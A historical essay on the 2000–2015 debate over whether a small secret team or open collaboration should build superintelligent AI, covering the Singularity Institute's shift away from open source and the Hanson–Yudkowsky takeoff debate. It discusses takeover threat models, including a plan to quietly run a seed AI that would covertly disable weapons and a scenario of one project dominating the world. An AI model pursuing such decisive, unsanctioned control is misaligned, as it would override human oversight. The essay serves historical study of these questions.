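# Small secret teams or open collaboration: the early debate over who should build safe AI, 2000 to 2015

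## What was the argument about, and who took part?

The early debate over who should build safe AI ran from about 2000 to 2015, mostly on mailing lists and blogs. It was about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some participants wanted a small, selected group to build the first one in private, before anybody less careful could. Others wanted the work done in the open, so that outside scientists, programmers and the public could inspect it and object to it. A few argued for delay instead.

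The argument started from the premise that people might build smarter-than-human AI within decades. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) later listed writers, from the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 to the philosopher David Chalmers in 2010, who expected AI to match humans in almost every field and then speed up the design of its own successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) was in more of a hurry than most. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he set 2010 as the target date for the "Singularity", a term he borrowed from earlier writers for the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, and he thought 2005 would be better. He meant these dates as deadlines, not forecasts, because he believed that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and that an AI had to come first. Both dates passed without such an AI, but the question of who should build one did not depend on them.

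People on both sides also believed that whoever built the first superintelligence might determine what came after. Bill Hibbard, who favoured openness, pointed out in *Open Source AI* (2008) that an AI can help its owners stop others from building AI, which is much less true of a nuclear or biological weapon. If that is right, there may be no second project to correct the first, so it matters a great deal who runs the first one and who can watch them.

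### The terms

Yudkowsky planned to write a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and improves its own design until it is superintelligent. For example, it might find a faster way of searching for improvements to its own code, then use the faster search to find the next improvement. The nearest thing to a seed AI in 2000 was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat made up of rules of thumb, some of which rewrote others. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called it in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, though it had no general intelligence. Many of the rewritten rules crashed, and the program discarded them.

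The Singularity Institute used the term "Friendly AI", with a capital F, for a superintelligence designed so that its goals are good for people and stay that way. Yudkowsky and two others founded the Institute, a non-profit, in July 2000 to build one. For example, if a Friendly AI were told to settle a famous mathematical conjecture, it would not kill everybody by turning the solar system into computer hardware. The term described how the AI should behave but did not specify how to build it.

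A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in days or months, too fast for others to catch up or respond. An example would be a program that matched a competent programmer in March and outperformed every research laboratory on Earth by April. In 2001, Yudkowsky used the term more narrowly, to mean a jump that took "days or hours".

A closed team is a small, selected group that keeps its main results to itself and intends to build the AI as well as study it. The most important example here is the "private research team" that Yudkowsky switched to later in 2000 from his original plan for open-source development.

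Open development means building AI with published code or results that outsiders can inspect, use and change. One example is OpenCog, an open-source project that began in 2008 with a grant from the Singularity Institute and code donated by the company Novamente; eleven interns joined it that summer, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A laboratory can be open about some of these and not others, for instance by publishing its safety methods while keeping its code private.

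### Where the argument took place

The oldest venue was the Extropians email list, which began in the 1990s among transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to extend human life and abilities. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), which introduces a searchable archive, counts about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on everything from Mars to cryonics. Far fewer people worked seriously on any one topic. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the singularity as the novelist Vernor Vinge had described it, and 13 did. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records the exchange, which ended with two weeks of open discussion on the list.

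SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", opened in February 2000 as a list for more advanced discussion. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), which announced the list's first online chat, Yudkowsky called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and moderators could step in when people rehashed the basics. According to the chat room's page in 2004, "a dozen or more people" were there at any hour, and the group overlapped considerably with the Extropians' own room, which ran on the same machine.

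The debate later moved to blogs. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there until he founded LessWrong in February 2009, using his old posts as its initial content. When Wei Dai recommended LessWrong to another mailing list in *everything-list and the Singularity*, he explained that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored the site and that Yudkowsky effectively "owned" it. Although LessWrong was not neutral, the Institute's critics published there, and its staff answered them in public.

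The debate had a small academic outlet in the conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The first conference took place at the University of Memphis in March 2008, and its proceedings include a five-page paper by Hibbard arguing for open-source AI.

### The people

- Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute at the age of twenty and made most of the case for a closed team.
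- Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, supplied an admiring blurb for *Creating Friendly AI*, later directed research at the Institute, and led OpenCog.
- Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had released his own visualisation software as open source since 1989, and wanted open AI designs together with government regulation.
- Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that one small project could outrun the rest of the world; Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected their exchange on the point.
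- Wei Dai, who wrote on nearly all of these lists and forums, argued against the Institute's plan from 2004 onwards.
- Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Institute, worked on arms races in AI and defended the small team as one that would be able to stop.
- Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, examined the Institute as a possible recipient of donations and declined to recommend it.
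- Luke Muehlhauser joined the Institute as an intern in April 2011 and was its executive director by November.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and another member of the Extropians list, founded the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote the 2016 analysis of openness.

These people did not form two fixed camps. Goertzel ran an open-source project inside an organisation whose founder had rejected open source. Before Karnofsky published his critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Muehlhauser read it and told him that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

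Much of the record is mailing-list posts and forum comments by a few dozen people. They wrote quickly, often to friends, and some changed their minds within months. Even basic facts can be hard to establish. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai remarked that everyone on LessWrong had known twelve years earlier that the Institute meant to build a Friendly AI itself, but that showing this now took hard-to-find evidence. One person who replied had spent several hours a week with the Institute's researchers for about a decade, and remembered that the plan was instead to make technical progress, build a public research field, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the decisions. Others answered with links to documents from 2001. A single post is better evidence of what its author thought that week than of what an organisation intended.

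### Four claims that need separating

People who argued about the closed team often treated it as one proposal, to take or leave whole. The case for it contains at least four claims:

- Secrecy protects. If the team keeps its results to itself, careless or malicious people cannot use them.
- The builders can manage their own ego. Ambition and vanity will not bend what they build, or what they do with the power it gives them.
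- The team does not need outsiders to check its work. It can do without external review, meaning scrutiny by competent people whom the team did not choose and cannot overrule.
- The team must avoid errors, because nobody can undo them. This is a claim about recoverability: whether anyone can notice an error and put it right before the harm is permanent.

None of these guarantees the others. A well-intentioned team could make a fatal mathematical mistake, and a team that got the mathematics right could use the result to rule everyone else. A team might also keep its code from the public but show all of it to inspectors with the power to refuse approval.

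The participants accepted some of the claims and rejected others. Hibbard is the clearest case on the open side. He admitted in 2008 that open-source AI "may enable malicious and incompetent people to build harmful AIs", which concedes a good part of the argument for secrecy. But in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he had written that history "teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals", and he wanted as many people as possible to search the design for flaws. He thought even a mathematical proof that an AI would stay friendly would need this scrutiny, because proposed proofs often contain errors and open publication is the best way to find them. He also thought that well-meaning and competent people would out-compete malicious builders. That would take time, but he expected perhaps years or decades between human-level AI and any intelligence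 explosion.

Dai accepted the claim about irreversible error but used it to argue against the closed team. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), he argued that the designers of a Friendly AI would have to take positions on unsolved problems in philosophy, and that many of those positions might then become fixed forever. Shulman had defended the small team by arguing that its members could "actually stop and abandon a line of research" they could not show to be safe. Dai worried that they might see no reason to stop. He told Yudkowsky that his fear about the philosophical problems was "that you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly," not that the project would fail and waste its donors' money. On this view, the harder an error is to undo, the less a team should rely on its own confidence. Dai did not conclude that anyone should publish the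 code. In 2004 he had suggested that the Institute put more effort into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying ways to raise human intelligence.

Yudkowsky once believed in a hard takeoff and still wanted everything open. In a message to the Extropians list in August 1999, he imagined some open-source seed AI code, a planetary computer network and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory, and predicted that "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic." He meant this as reassurance. A fast takeoff is an argument for secrecy only if one also assumes that the AI may turn out badly and that some builders are much more likely than others to get it right.

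*Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, relies on that addition. In its central example, a careful Dr. Good works out the principles of AI but holds off on building a superintelligence until the safety work is finished. He releases what he has so far on the internet, where a Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches it on. This is a strong argument against publishing the plans, provided that they are nearly sufficient and the takeoff is fast, but it gives no reason to think that Dr. Good can do without a second opinion. A few months later, Bostrom took an intermediate position. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make a race closer and leave the leaders unable to take precautions that would slow them down.

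The four claims looked like one because of the expected speed of the singularity. By Hibbard's account, Goertzel suggested during the 2003 discussion on SL4 that a key difference between the sides was how quickly they thought the singularity would develop. If the decisive period lasts a few days, a leaked design is a catastrophe, and there is no time for outside review or for correcting errors. If it lasts twenty years, all of that is open to question. The claim about ego doesn't depend on speed, since a fast takeoff would make a small group more powerful but no more trustworthy.

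### Dates

Most of the dates before 2014 follow Timelines.

- 1 January 2000: Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* on the Extropians list, proposing open-source development of AI.
- 27 July 2000: Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute. By September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the *Plan* obsolete.
- 15 June 2001: The Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.
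- 9 May 2003: Hibbard posted his critique of the Institute's guidelines to the AGI and SL4 lists.
- May 2004: Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.
- March 2008: The first AGI conference met in Memphis. OpenCog began the same year.
- November and December 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff on Overcoming Bias.
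- 2010: Shane Legg and others founded the AI company DeepMind.
- 11 May 2012: Karnofsky published his critique of the Institute on LessWrong.
- 30 January 2013: The Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- December 2015: The founders of OpenAI announced a laboratory with openness in its name, and *Should AI Be Open?* appeared within days.

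## Why did the Singularity Institute drop open source for a private team?

The Singularity Institute's first plan, *The Plan to Singularity*, was open. Yudkowsky wrote it before the Institute existed, and it was partly an argument for founding the Institute.

Yudkowsky favoured open source mostly because of the labour involved. He thought that earlier AI researchers had relied on a few simple principles because their computers could run nothing bigger, and that a real mind would take a huge amount of original programming. A group that tried to "go it alone" would use up its money on a few basic algorithms and on the tools to write its tools. He argued that a closed project has to pay for every bright idea, while an open one attracts more programmers if the idea is bright enough. His model was Linux, the free operating system that volunteers had written over the internet.

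He also wanted speed. He expected the Institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people, and thought it could probably reach the Singularity with that much funding "given unlimited time". But he wanted to get there before nanotechnology arrived, and he wanted the kind of growth the Web had just been through, which he thought required a whole industry.

### Aicore, Flare and the quiet ending

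The industry would grow around Aicore, an open-source architecture for AI programs. Programmers would extend it with modules for particular subjects, which Yudkowsky called "domdules". To analyse a company's cash flow, for example, someone would write a module describing how cash flow behaves, and Aicore would supply general abilities such as planning and prediction. The module had to represent the subject in data structures, detect simple facts about it, work out how those facts affected a goal, and produce a design that met the goal.

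Aicore's first big use would be helping programmers find bugs and write business software more cheaply. Companies would adopt it to save money and improve it to increase their profits. In doing so, they would train an AI to work on source code, the skill a seed AI needs to improve itself.

Flare was a proposed programming language that would store programs, their data and their running state in XML, a text format for labelled data, so that programmers could attach notes to any part of a program. It existed only as half a megabyte of private notes, and Yudkowsky confessed to "the sin of aggravated vaporware" for describing it. He wanted to begin with Flare anyway, because it was easier to explain than Aicore and he could hand it to somebody else. He guessed that Aicore would need four years to find a substantial number of users, leaving six years for everything else before the target date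 of 2010.

The plan also called for an "egoless" culture, a term from Weinberg, who had observed that software improves much faster where programmers are not territorial about their code and encourage others to look for bugs in it. Yudkowsky thought a project leader could stay egoless either by having no authority over the volunteers and knowing it, like a student who runs a project in spare time, or by being very self-aware, which he believed came from studying evolutionary psychology. He chose self-awareness for the Institute. This was the weaker safeguard, because volunteers can see whether a leader has power over them but have to take self-awareness on trust.

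The openness was also limited, because outsiders could contribute code but would have no say in whether to run the finished AI. Yudkowsky thought the final project, a seed AI called Elisson, might need a centralised effort. When it looked ready, the Institute would "quietly" rent the best available supercomputer and run it. He had earlier planned to run it across the internet, but dropped the idea largely because the publicity might bring protests or regulation. He wanted committed believers at the top, partly so that nobody would get "cold feet when the day comes to run the Last Program". In his plan, the resulting superintelligence would develop nanotechnology, and tiny machines would spread unnoticed until they could disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots.

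### The change of plan

The open-source plan lasted eight months. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky withdrew large parts of it on 1 September 2000, five weeks after the Institute's founding. According to a note at the top of the surviving copy, which he last edited in April 2001, the Institute "does not currently plan to develop via an open-source method". It now planned three stages of a seed AI, designed by a private research team, in place of the long sequence of Flare, Aicore and an AI industry.

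Yudkowsky attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, and referred readers to *Coding a Transhuman AI 2*, a design document he had first released that May. He now thought a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had expected. If it proved harder, the open-source plan would still be "a valid fallback".

The reversal depended on an estimate of how much work it would take to build a mind. In January the task had seemed too complex for any one project with realistic funding, but by September it seemed that one project might manage it. The new estimate came from a design on paper, which is a poor basis for judging how much work a program will take. Yudkowsky had warned in the *Plan* that his development times were "wild guesses".

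He gave a fuller explanation on the Extropians list on 12 July 2001. A member who signed as "Reason" had asked why the Institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where programmers develop open-source software together, and whether ten or twenty part-time volunteers could do any harm. Yudkowsky replied that he "used to plan that way", and gave these reasons against it:

- Open source works best when people already understand the thing they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first version of Unix.
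- Volunteers are hard to attract without running code that "does something cool", and a general intelligence might need a great deal of programming before it could do anything at all.
- Open source suits a loose team whose members work in rough synchronisation. An AI would probably need "a very tightly knit team", especially in its early phases.

These are all engineering reasons. He didn't mention leaks, careless rivals or dangerous AIs.

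Yudkowsky said he had learned this from reading Eric S. Raymond, the best-known writer on open source. This is a little odd, because the *Plan* had cited Raymond's essays as the case for open source and had already described most of the same problems. Yudkowsky had written there that volunteers would not come until they had something they could "easily run and see working", that a team in one place would probably work considerably faster, and that Aicore might suffer from severe disagreements about how minds should work. He needed volunteers then, so he planned to manage these problems. Once he thought a small team could do the job, he no longer had a reason to accept the problems.

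The engineering reasons are good reasons to keep early design work in a small group, but they get weaker once people understand the design and the code runs. They also have no bearing on whether outsiders may read the code, since a small team can turn away contributions and still publish everything it writes.

Yudkowsky said that the Institute might still develop tools as open source, and that it already planned to do so for at least one. This was probably Flare, because eleven days later the Institute announced that it had formally begun developing the language under a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin. The Institute cancelled the project in 2003.

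### When safety became a reason

Yudkowsky was already writing about safety when he gave his engineering reasons. A month earlier, he had set out the background to the Institute's guidelines for developing a Friendly AI in the nearly 280-page *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001). But he then treated friendliness as something to design into the AI and had not yet offered it on the list as a reason for keeping the design private.

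In a January 2024 history, MIRI explained that its founders had wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think he had been "completely wrong" about this, and "around 2003" the Institute turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that are good for people.

This gave the Institute a reason for secrecy unrelated to how programmers like to work. A leak matters far more if most superintelligence designs turn out badly than if every superintelligence turns out moral.

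The date of 2003 is only approximate. The Institute's tax return for its first year already gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly" AI, and Timelines spreads Yudkowsky's change of mind over 2000 to 2003. A gradual shift fits the documents better than a sudden one. But the private team clearly came before the turn to alignment, so fear of leaks is a poor explanation of the original decision. The safety argument was not necessarily a pretext, since people often find better reasons for something they are already doing.

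### How long did the plan to build last?

The Institute had trouble finding members for the private team that its founder, Yudkowsky, wanted. In April 2003, according to Timelines, he told the SL4 list that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. The book plan probably became the long series of blog posts that he later used to start LessWrong. By MIRI's own account, its main work from about 2006 to 2012 was building communities concerned with rationality and with risks to human survival. Much of this effort went into blogs and conferences.

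Meanwhile the Institute kept rewriting the statement of purpose on its tax returns:

| Years | Stated purpose, as collected by Timelines |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI; support research and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI; foster a research community; improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |
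| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, by research, raising awareness, advice and, "as necessary", building one |

The shift to theory in 2010 is the biggest change, because an organisation can develop a theory without ever writing the AI. Some of the rewording may reflect who worked there. The term "Artificial General Intelligence" appeared in the year Goertzel became director of research, before the open-source OpenCog project, and the emphasis on theory appeared in the year he stepped down.

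In a video that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky still said that his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then "go and actually build one". He summed up the reasoning behind the Institute as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The remarks may be older, since a commenter who quoted the video under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* did not know when Yudkowsky recorded it.

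In its *Strategic Plan* of August 2011, the Singularity Institute aimed to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, gather people and money, and run itself better. The plan contains no project to build an AI. If donations held steady, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and return to research. If they grew by $500,000, the Institute would hire two more full-time researchers and run a summer programme for young people who did well in mathematics and computing contests.

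This is weaker evidence against a plan to build an AI than it seems. The theory had to come first no matter who wrote the program, and talented young mathematicians would be useful either way, so a document about priorities for 2011 and 2012 might have read much the same whether or not the Institute meant to build an AI later. It does suggest that building one was not among the tasks planned for those two years.

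The new management was less committed to building a Friendly AI than Yudkowsky was. In *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a 2012 series of posts on strategy, Muehlhauser listed "forming a Friendly AI team" as one of several possible interventions, along with raising awareness and studying ways to confine an AGI. Early the next year he and Yudkowsky rewrote the bylaws. In a footnote to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser described the result as a compromise. He was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build a Friendly AI, and hoped it would never have to. He added that few people gave a non-profit research organisation much chance of being first.

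He kept the option open because he worried that the world's elites would not take the problem seriously until AI was only a few decades away, when there might be too little time to develop the mathematics. The compromise was the phrase "as necessary", which did not specify who would decide what was necessary, though presumably MIRI would have.

### The October 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013 MIRI discussed its strategy with three sceptics. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he had noticed that he, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei kept complaining about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. In the edited transcript (MIRI 2014), Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly be thinking about "building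 its own FAI" (Friendly AI) or about producing public goods, meaning results that anyone could use.

Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". He did not insist that it happen "in MIRI's basement", but he thought it would take a project with far more concern for safety, from the beginning, than he saw in any existing one. He had never had much hope of approaching an unrelated AGI project in thirty years' time and handing over results that would make its AI safe.

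Much of this depends on whether anyone can add safety to an AI that somebody else has designed. If they can, a non-profit can publish its results for builders to use and never build an AI itself. If safety has to be part of the design from the start, published results won't make a project safe if it ignored them early on, and people who care about safety need their own project or one run by people who think as they do.

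Yudkowsky believed that Friendliness had to be designed into an AI from the start. He was willing to use other people's components in a Friendly AI, such as a vision system that used a well-understood learning algorithm, but he did not think anybody could add a Friendly architecture to a finished AI. He worried most about the parts of a system that control how it modifies itself, where an error could "twist the future purpose of the system".

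Steinhardt thought the timing of safety work was a matter of degree. He argued that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development it can be added. Building safety in from the start needs the least technical work but requires persuading the builders to do it. Amodei pointed out that people were not designing perceptual systems with safety in mind, and that nobody could see exactly what went on inside them. He doubted that an AI containing such systems would necessarily be dangerous, because it might well understand their limitations.

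They also disagreed about how much help to expect from everyone else. According to MIRI's summary of the conversation (2014), Karnofsky expected many of the hardest problems to become easier later, when researchers would have more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that by then there might be no time left. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to rally people to take useful action on safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Someone who expects as little help from others as Yudkowsky did has much more reason to want a dedicated team.

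He was not keeping the theory secret, however. He told the others that his next task was to write up the field's unsolved problems without delay, and he was considering posting the first draft on Facebook. He expected academics to be useful only after MIRI had at least half solved a problem. Muehlhauser also wanted to concentrate on technical research because it attracted cleverer people than strategy did and universities were more receptive to it.

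### Was "build it ourselves" ever the firm plan?

People who knew the Institute still disagree about what it planned to do. When Dai reopened the question in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he first wrote that MIRI had planned to build a Friendly AI that would take over the world to reduce the risks to human survival. After an argument in the comments, he changed this to a "world-altering" Friendly AI. The main objector, who remembered MIRI as an organisation for research and field-building, saw a huge difference between trying to take over the world and hoping that whoever builds a powerful AI, ideally somebody legitimate, will use it to make the world safer. But after rereading the old threads, the objector granted that there had been "a real strategic debate at the time" and that a number of people had argued for "just going and building it".

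Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, wrote that "MIRI isn't an AGI shop" and distinguished its own strategy from what it wants "some group in the world to do". He was discussing MIRI's strategy at the end of 2017 or later, so his remark is weak evidence of what the Institute intended in 2003 or 2011.

Whether the Institute meant to build the AI itself seems to depend on the person and the year. Building it was the Institute's official purpose at first, and it was still Yudkowsky's aim in the video. By 2013 it was a last resort in the bylaws, and the executive director hoped it would stay one. Even Yudkowsky's commitment was conditional. In an old paper that the objector quoted, he wrote that he might "switch jobs" if some way of enhancing human intelligence proved easier and safer than Friendly AI. Dai guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the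 most eager to take part in building a world-altering AI and the most influential person there.

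## Could one small project outrun the rest of the world?

Anyone at the Singularity Institute who wanted to build the AI in private had to believe that a small team could build it first and stay ahead. If it couldn't, secrecy would protect very little, because other groups would soon reach the same results, and the good character of the team's members would matter only in proportion to their share of the field. But if one group could go from an ordinary research budget to controlling most of the world economy before anyone caught up, it would matter enormously who its members were and what goals they had given the AI.

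Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, after a shorter exchange that June. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and both wanted some people to work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single AI might suddenly leave everyone else behind, a takeoff they called "foom".

### The UberTool business plan

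On 12 November Hanson asked his readers to imagine being venture capitalists reading a business plan. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, as a better lathe might help to make a better drill and vice versa. It plans to spend millions of dollars on repeated rounds of improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

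He thought such loops usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been big enough and lasted long enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would have to do something comparable to the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and that farming was too low a standard. He would also distrust UberTool if it talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a product would not talk that way.

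Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

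Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubted that even traveling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. This is only one case, and Engelbart never suggested his team would take over the world. But he had the right idea, a skilled team and a long head start, which is most of what the Institute hoped to have.

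### What an AI could change that Engelbart couldn't

Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI. In his view, Engelbart's engineers might get better equipment every year, but their brains stayed the same.

Yudkowsky had set out the general idea in June. Natural selection can produce a better amoeba without changing its own process of mutation, reproduction and selection. Writing and science made people better at thinking, but had only a shallow effect on the brain. In each case, the part that does the improving mostly stays the same. Yudkowsky called this part the "protected meta level" and thought it explained why progress had been as steady as it was. An AI that understood its own source code could rewrite that part too, so he saw no reason to expect the old growth rates to continue.

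He illustrated this with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows in a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance covered so far, the distance grows exponentially. In symbols, with *x* for the AI's ability, the two cases are:

- dx/dt = c, when outside engineers improve the AI at a steady rate
- dx/dt = kx, when the AI does the improving and gets better at it as its ability grows

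Exponential growth is not enough for a takeover, since the world economy already grows roughly exponentially. A more general model is dx/dt = kxᵖ, where *x* is the AI's ability and *p* = 1 gives exponential growth. If *p* is less than 1, each doubling of ability takes longer than the one before. If *p* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time and *x* reaches infinity in finite time, which in practice means the AI runs into some physical limit.

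Yudkowsky thought that an AI feeding its ideas back into its own design would either barely improve or improve very rapidly, with only a narrow range of conditions in between leading to gradual improvement. He claimed this only as a rough, qualitative conclusion.

One objection is that each further improvement might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had produced humans with roughly constant effort, and had not seemed to take exponentially longer for each step. This is weak support, because the steps open to evolution may be quite unlike those open to a program editing itself. He admitted that his argument was still "mere analogic reasoning".

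Hanson tried to derive a testable prediction from the theory. If changes to the improving process matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should coincide with those changes. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago, and thought perhaps two fitted the prediction. Farming did not fit well, because few early farmers could write and what people wrote did not help farming much.

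Yudkowsky said he had never meant to predict growth rates. He gave the example of a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy to hunt 20% better. It would replace the old kind, and there would be fewer wolves, so counting wolves is a poor way to measure how fast evolution is improving them. He also thought that changes to the process of improvement itself were rare, so most of the record would consist of other things. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he hoped there was some other data to connect them to. This complaint is fair, because a fossil record too indirect to count against the theory cannot support it either.

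Hanson also objected that an AI with full power to change its own design might not be able to identify which changes would help. Eurisko, whose rewritten rules often crashed, had shown the problem on a small scale.

### Leaks, content and the last steps

On 16 November, Hanson came closest to spelling out what real-world evidence each man would have accepted. He listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in a market gets ahead of the rest, starting with ordinary products such as lawnmowers and mobile phones. The leader's advantage is larger if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, which he called "lumpy design", and smaller if it depends on many little ones. It is also smaller if competitors buy parts from one another, share technical standards, or can find out what the others are doing.

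Hanson thought leaks explained most of the difference in how far ahead the leaders of past transitions got. Humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't copy them. Early farmers could copy one another, as could early industrialists, so their leads were much smaller. Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was the first molecule that could copy itself, which had "no partners from outside" to trade improvements with. An AI project resembles the molecule only if its rivals can't copy its work or sell it anything useful.

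Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some, including whether competitors share each other's values. Engelbart had little reason to hide the mouse from his fellow scientists, but AI projects with different values, each hoping to be first to the "Holy Grail", would have good reason to hide their work. Leakage therefore depends partly on what the competitors believe. A team that expects a decisive lead will share less, which makes such a lead somewhat more likely.

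They also disagreed about how much of an AI's ability comes from its architecture, the general design of the mind, and how much from its content, the facts and skills it has learned. In a later post, "I Heart Cyc", Hanson sided with Eurisko's author, Douglas Lenat, who had concluded that architecture was overrated and that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. If Lenat was right, a small team would have to collect an enormous amount of knowledge and would probably do better by sharing the work. If architecture matters more, a few people with a deep insight might overtake everyone else.

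The third issue was the cost of the last steps. Hanson addressed it by describing the kind of AI he thought most likely to come first, the whole-brain emulation, which is a computer model of one person's brain detailed enough to talk and work like that person. He reckoned that nobody would fund a project with a 1% chance of success if it cost a trillion dollars, but that dozens of groups would try once the price fell below a billion. The first emulation to work would be too expensive to sell. Its makers would need to find thousands of small savings, get regulatory approval and persuade people to accept the product, while news of their success drew huge investments to their rivals. Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

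Carl Shulman replied that a year could be plenty. A worker who thinks a thousand times faster than a human would do a thousand years of thinking in one year, and a project could run millions of copies of its best and most loyal people. He also pointed out that organisations often keep technical secrets for months, and that armed forces have kept some for much longer when the people involved supported the cause. In his account, the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, and it kept its secrets from the Nazis more successfully.

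Hanson called Shulman's comments "crazy paranoid rants". He answered that human projects still leak far more information to one another than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees, and that copies of an ideologue would probably quarrel with each other as other ideologues do.

That was unfair to Shulman, whose scenario does describe how one project might end up in control of the world. But the scenario does little to support the Institute's case. In his most detailed version, the winner is a national government that controls a large share of the world's computers and already has nuclear weapons. Even if every step in his argument is correct, a handful of programmers funded by donations could not do the same.

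### Hanson's figure of less than 1%

On 18 November Hanson estimated the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it at "less than 1%" and said that Yudkowsky seemed to put it at over 10%.

People on LessWrong later repeated the figure as a 1% chance that AI would destroy the world, which is a different claim. Hanson's number left out any AI that grew powerful gradually. It also left out emulations, although he expected those to come first, in about two to six decades. And it counted takeovers that turned out well, since an overwhelmingly powerful AI could still be friendly. He thought the general risk from machine intelligence was large enough to be "well worth considering now".

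Hanson was much less sure about the pattern of past growth rates he relied on, and put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. Like Hanson, Goertzel had reservations about a hard takeoff.

Given the stakes, a chance of just under 1% is high enough to justify some work on the problem, but it is a poor reason to adopt a plan that succeeds only if one small team builds AI first. Anyone who accepted Hanson's number would do better to help whichever large projects were likely to build it, or to make it harder for any of them to get far ahead. Hanson recommended the second approach to people worried about one competitor dominating the rest.

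### The premise in 2026

Companies train the leading AI systems of 2026 on huge amounts of data rather than coding them by hand or scanning a brain, so neither man was arguing about quite the kind of AI that arrived. This makes Hanson's estimate hard to score directly, but one can still check the reasons behind it.

Money is the clearest of these. In 2011 the Singularity Institute needed another $500,000 in donations to expand. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, corporate investment in AI worldwide more than doubled in 2025, and private investment grew by 127.5%. Only very large companies, or start-ups with very rich backers, can now raise enough money to train a frontier model. This strongly supports Hanson's position on small teams.

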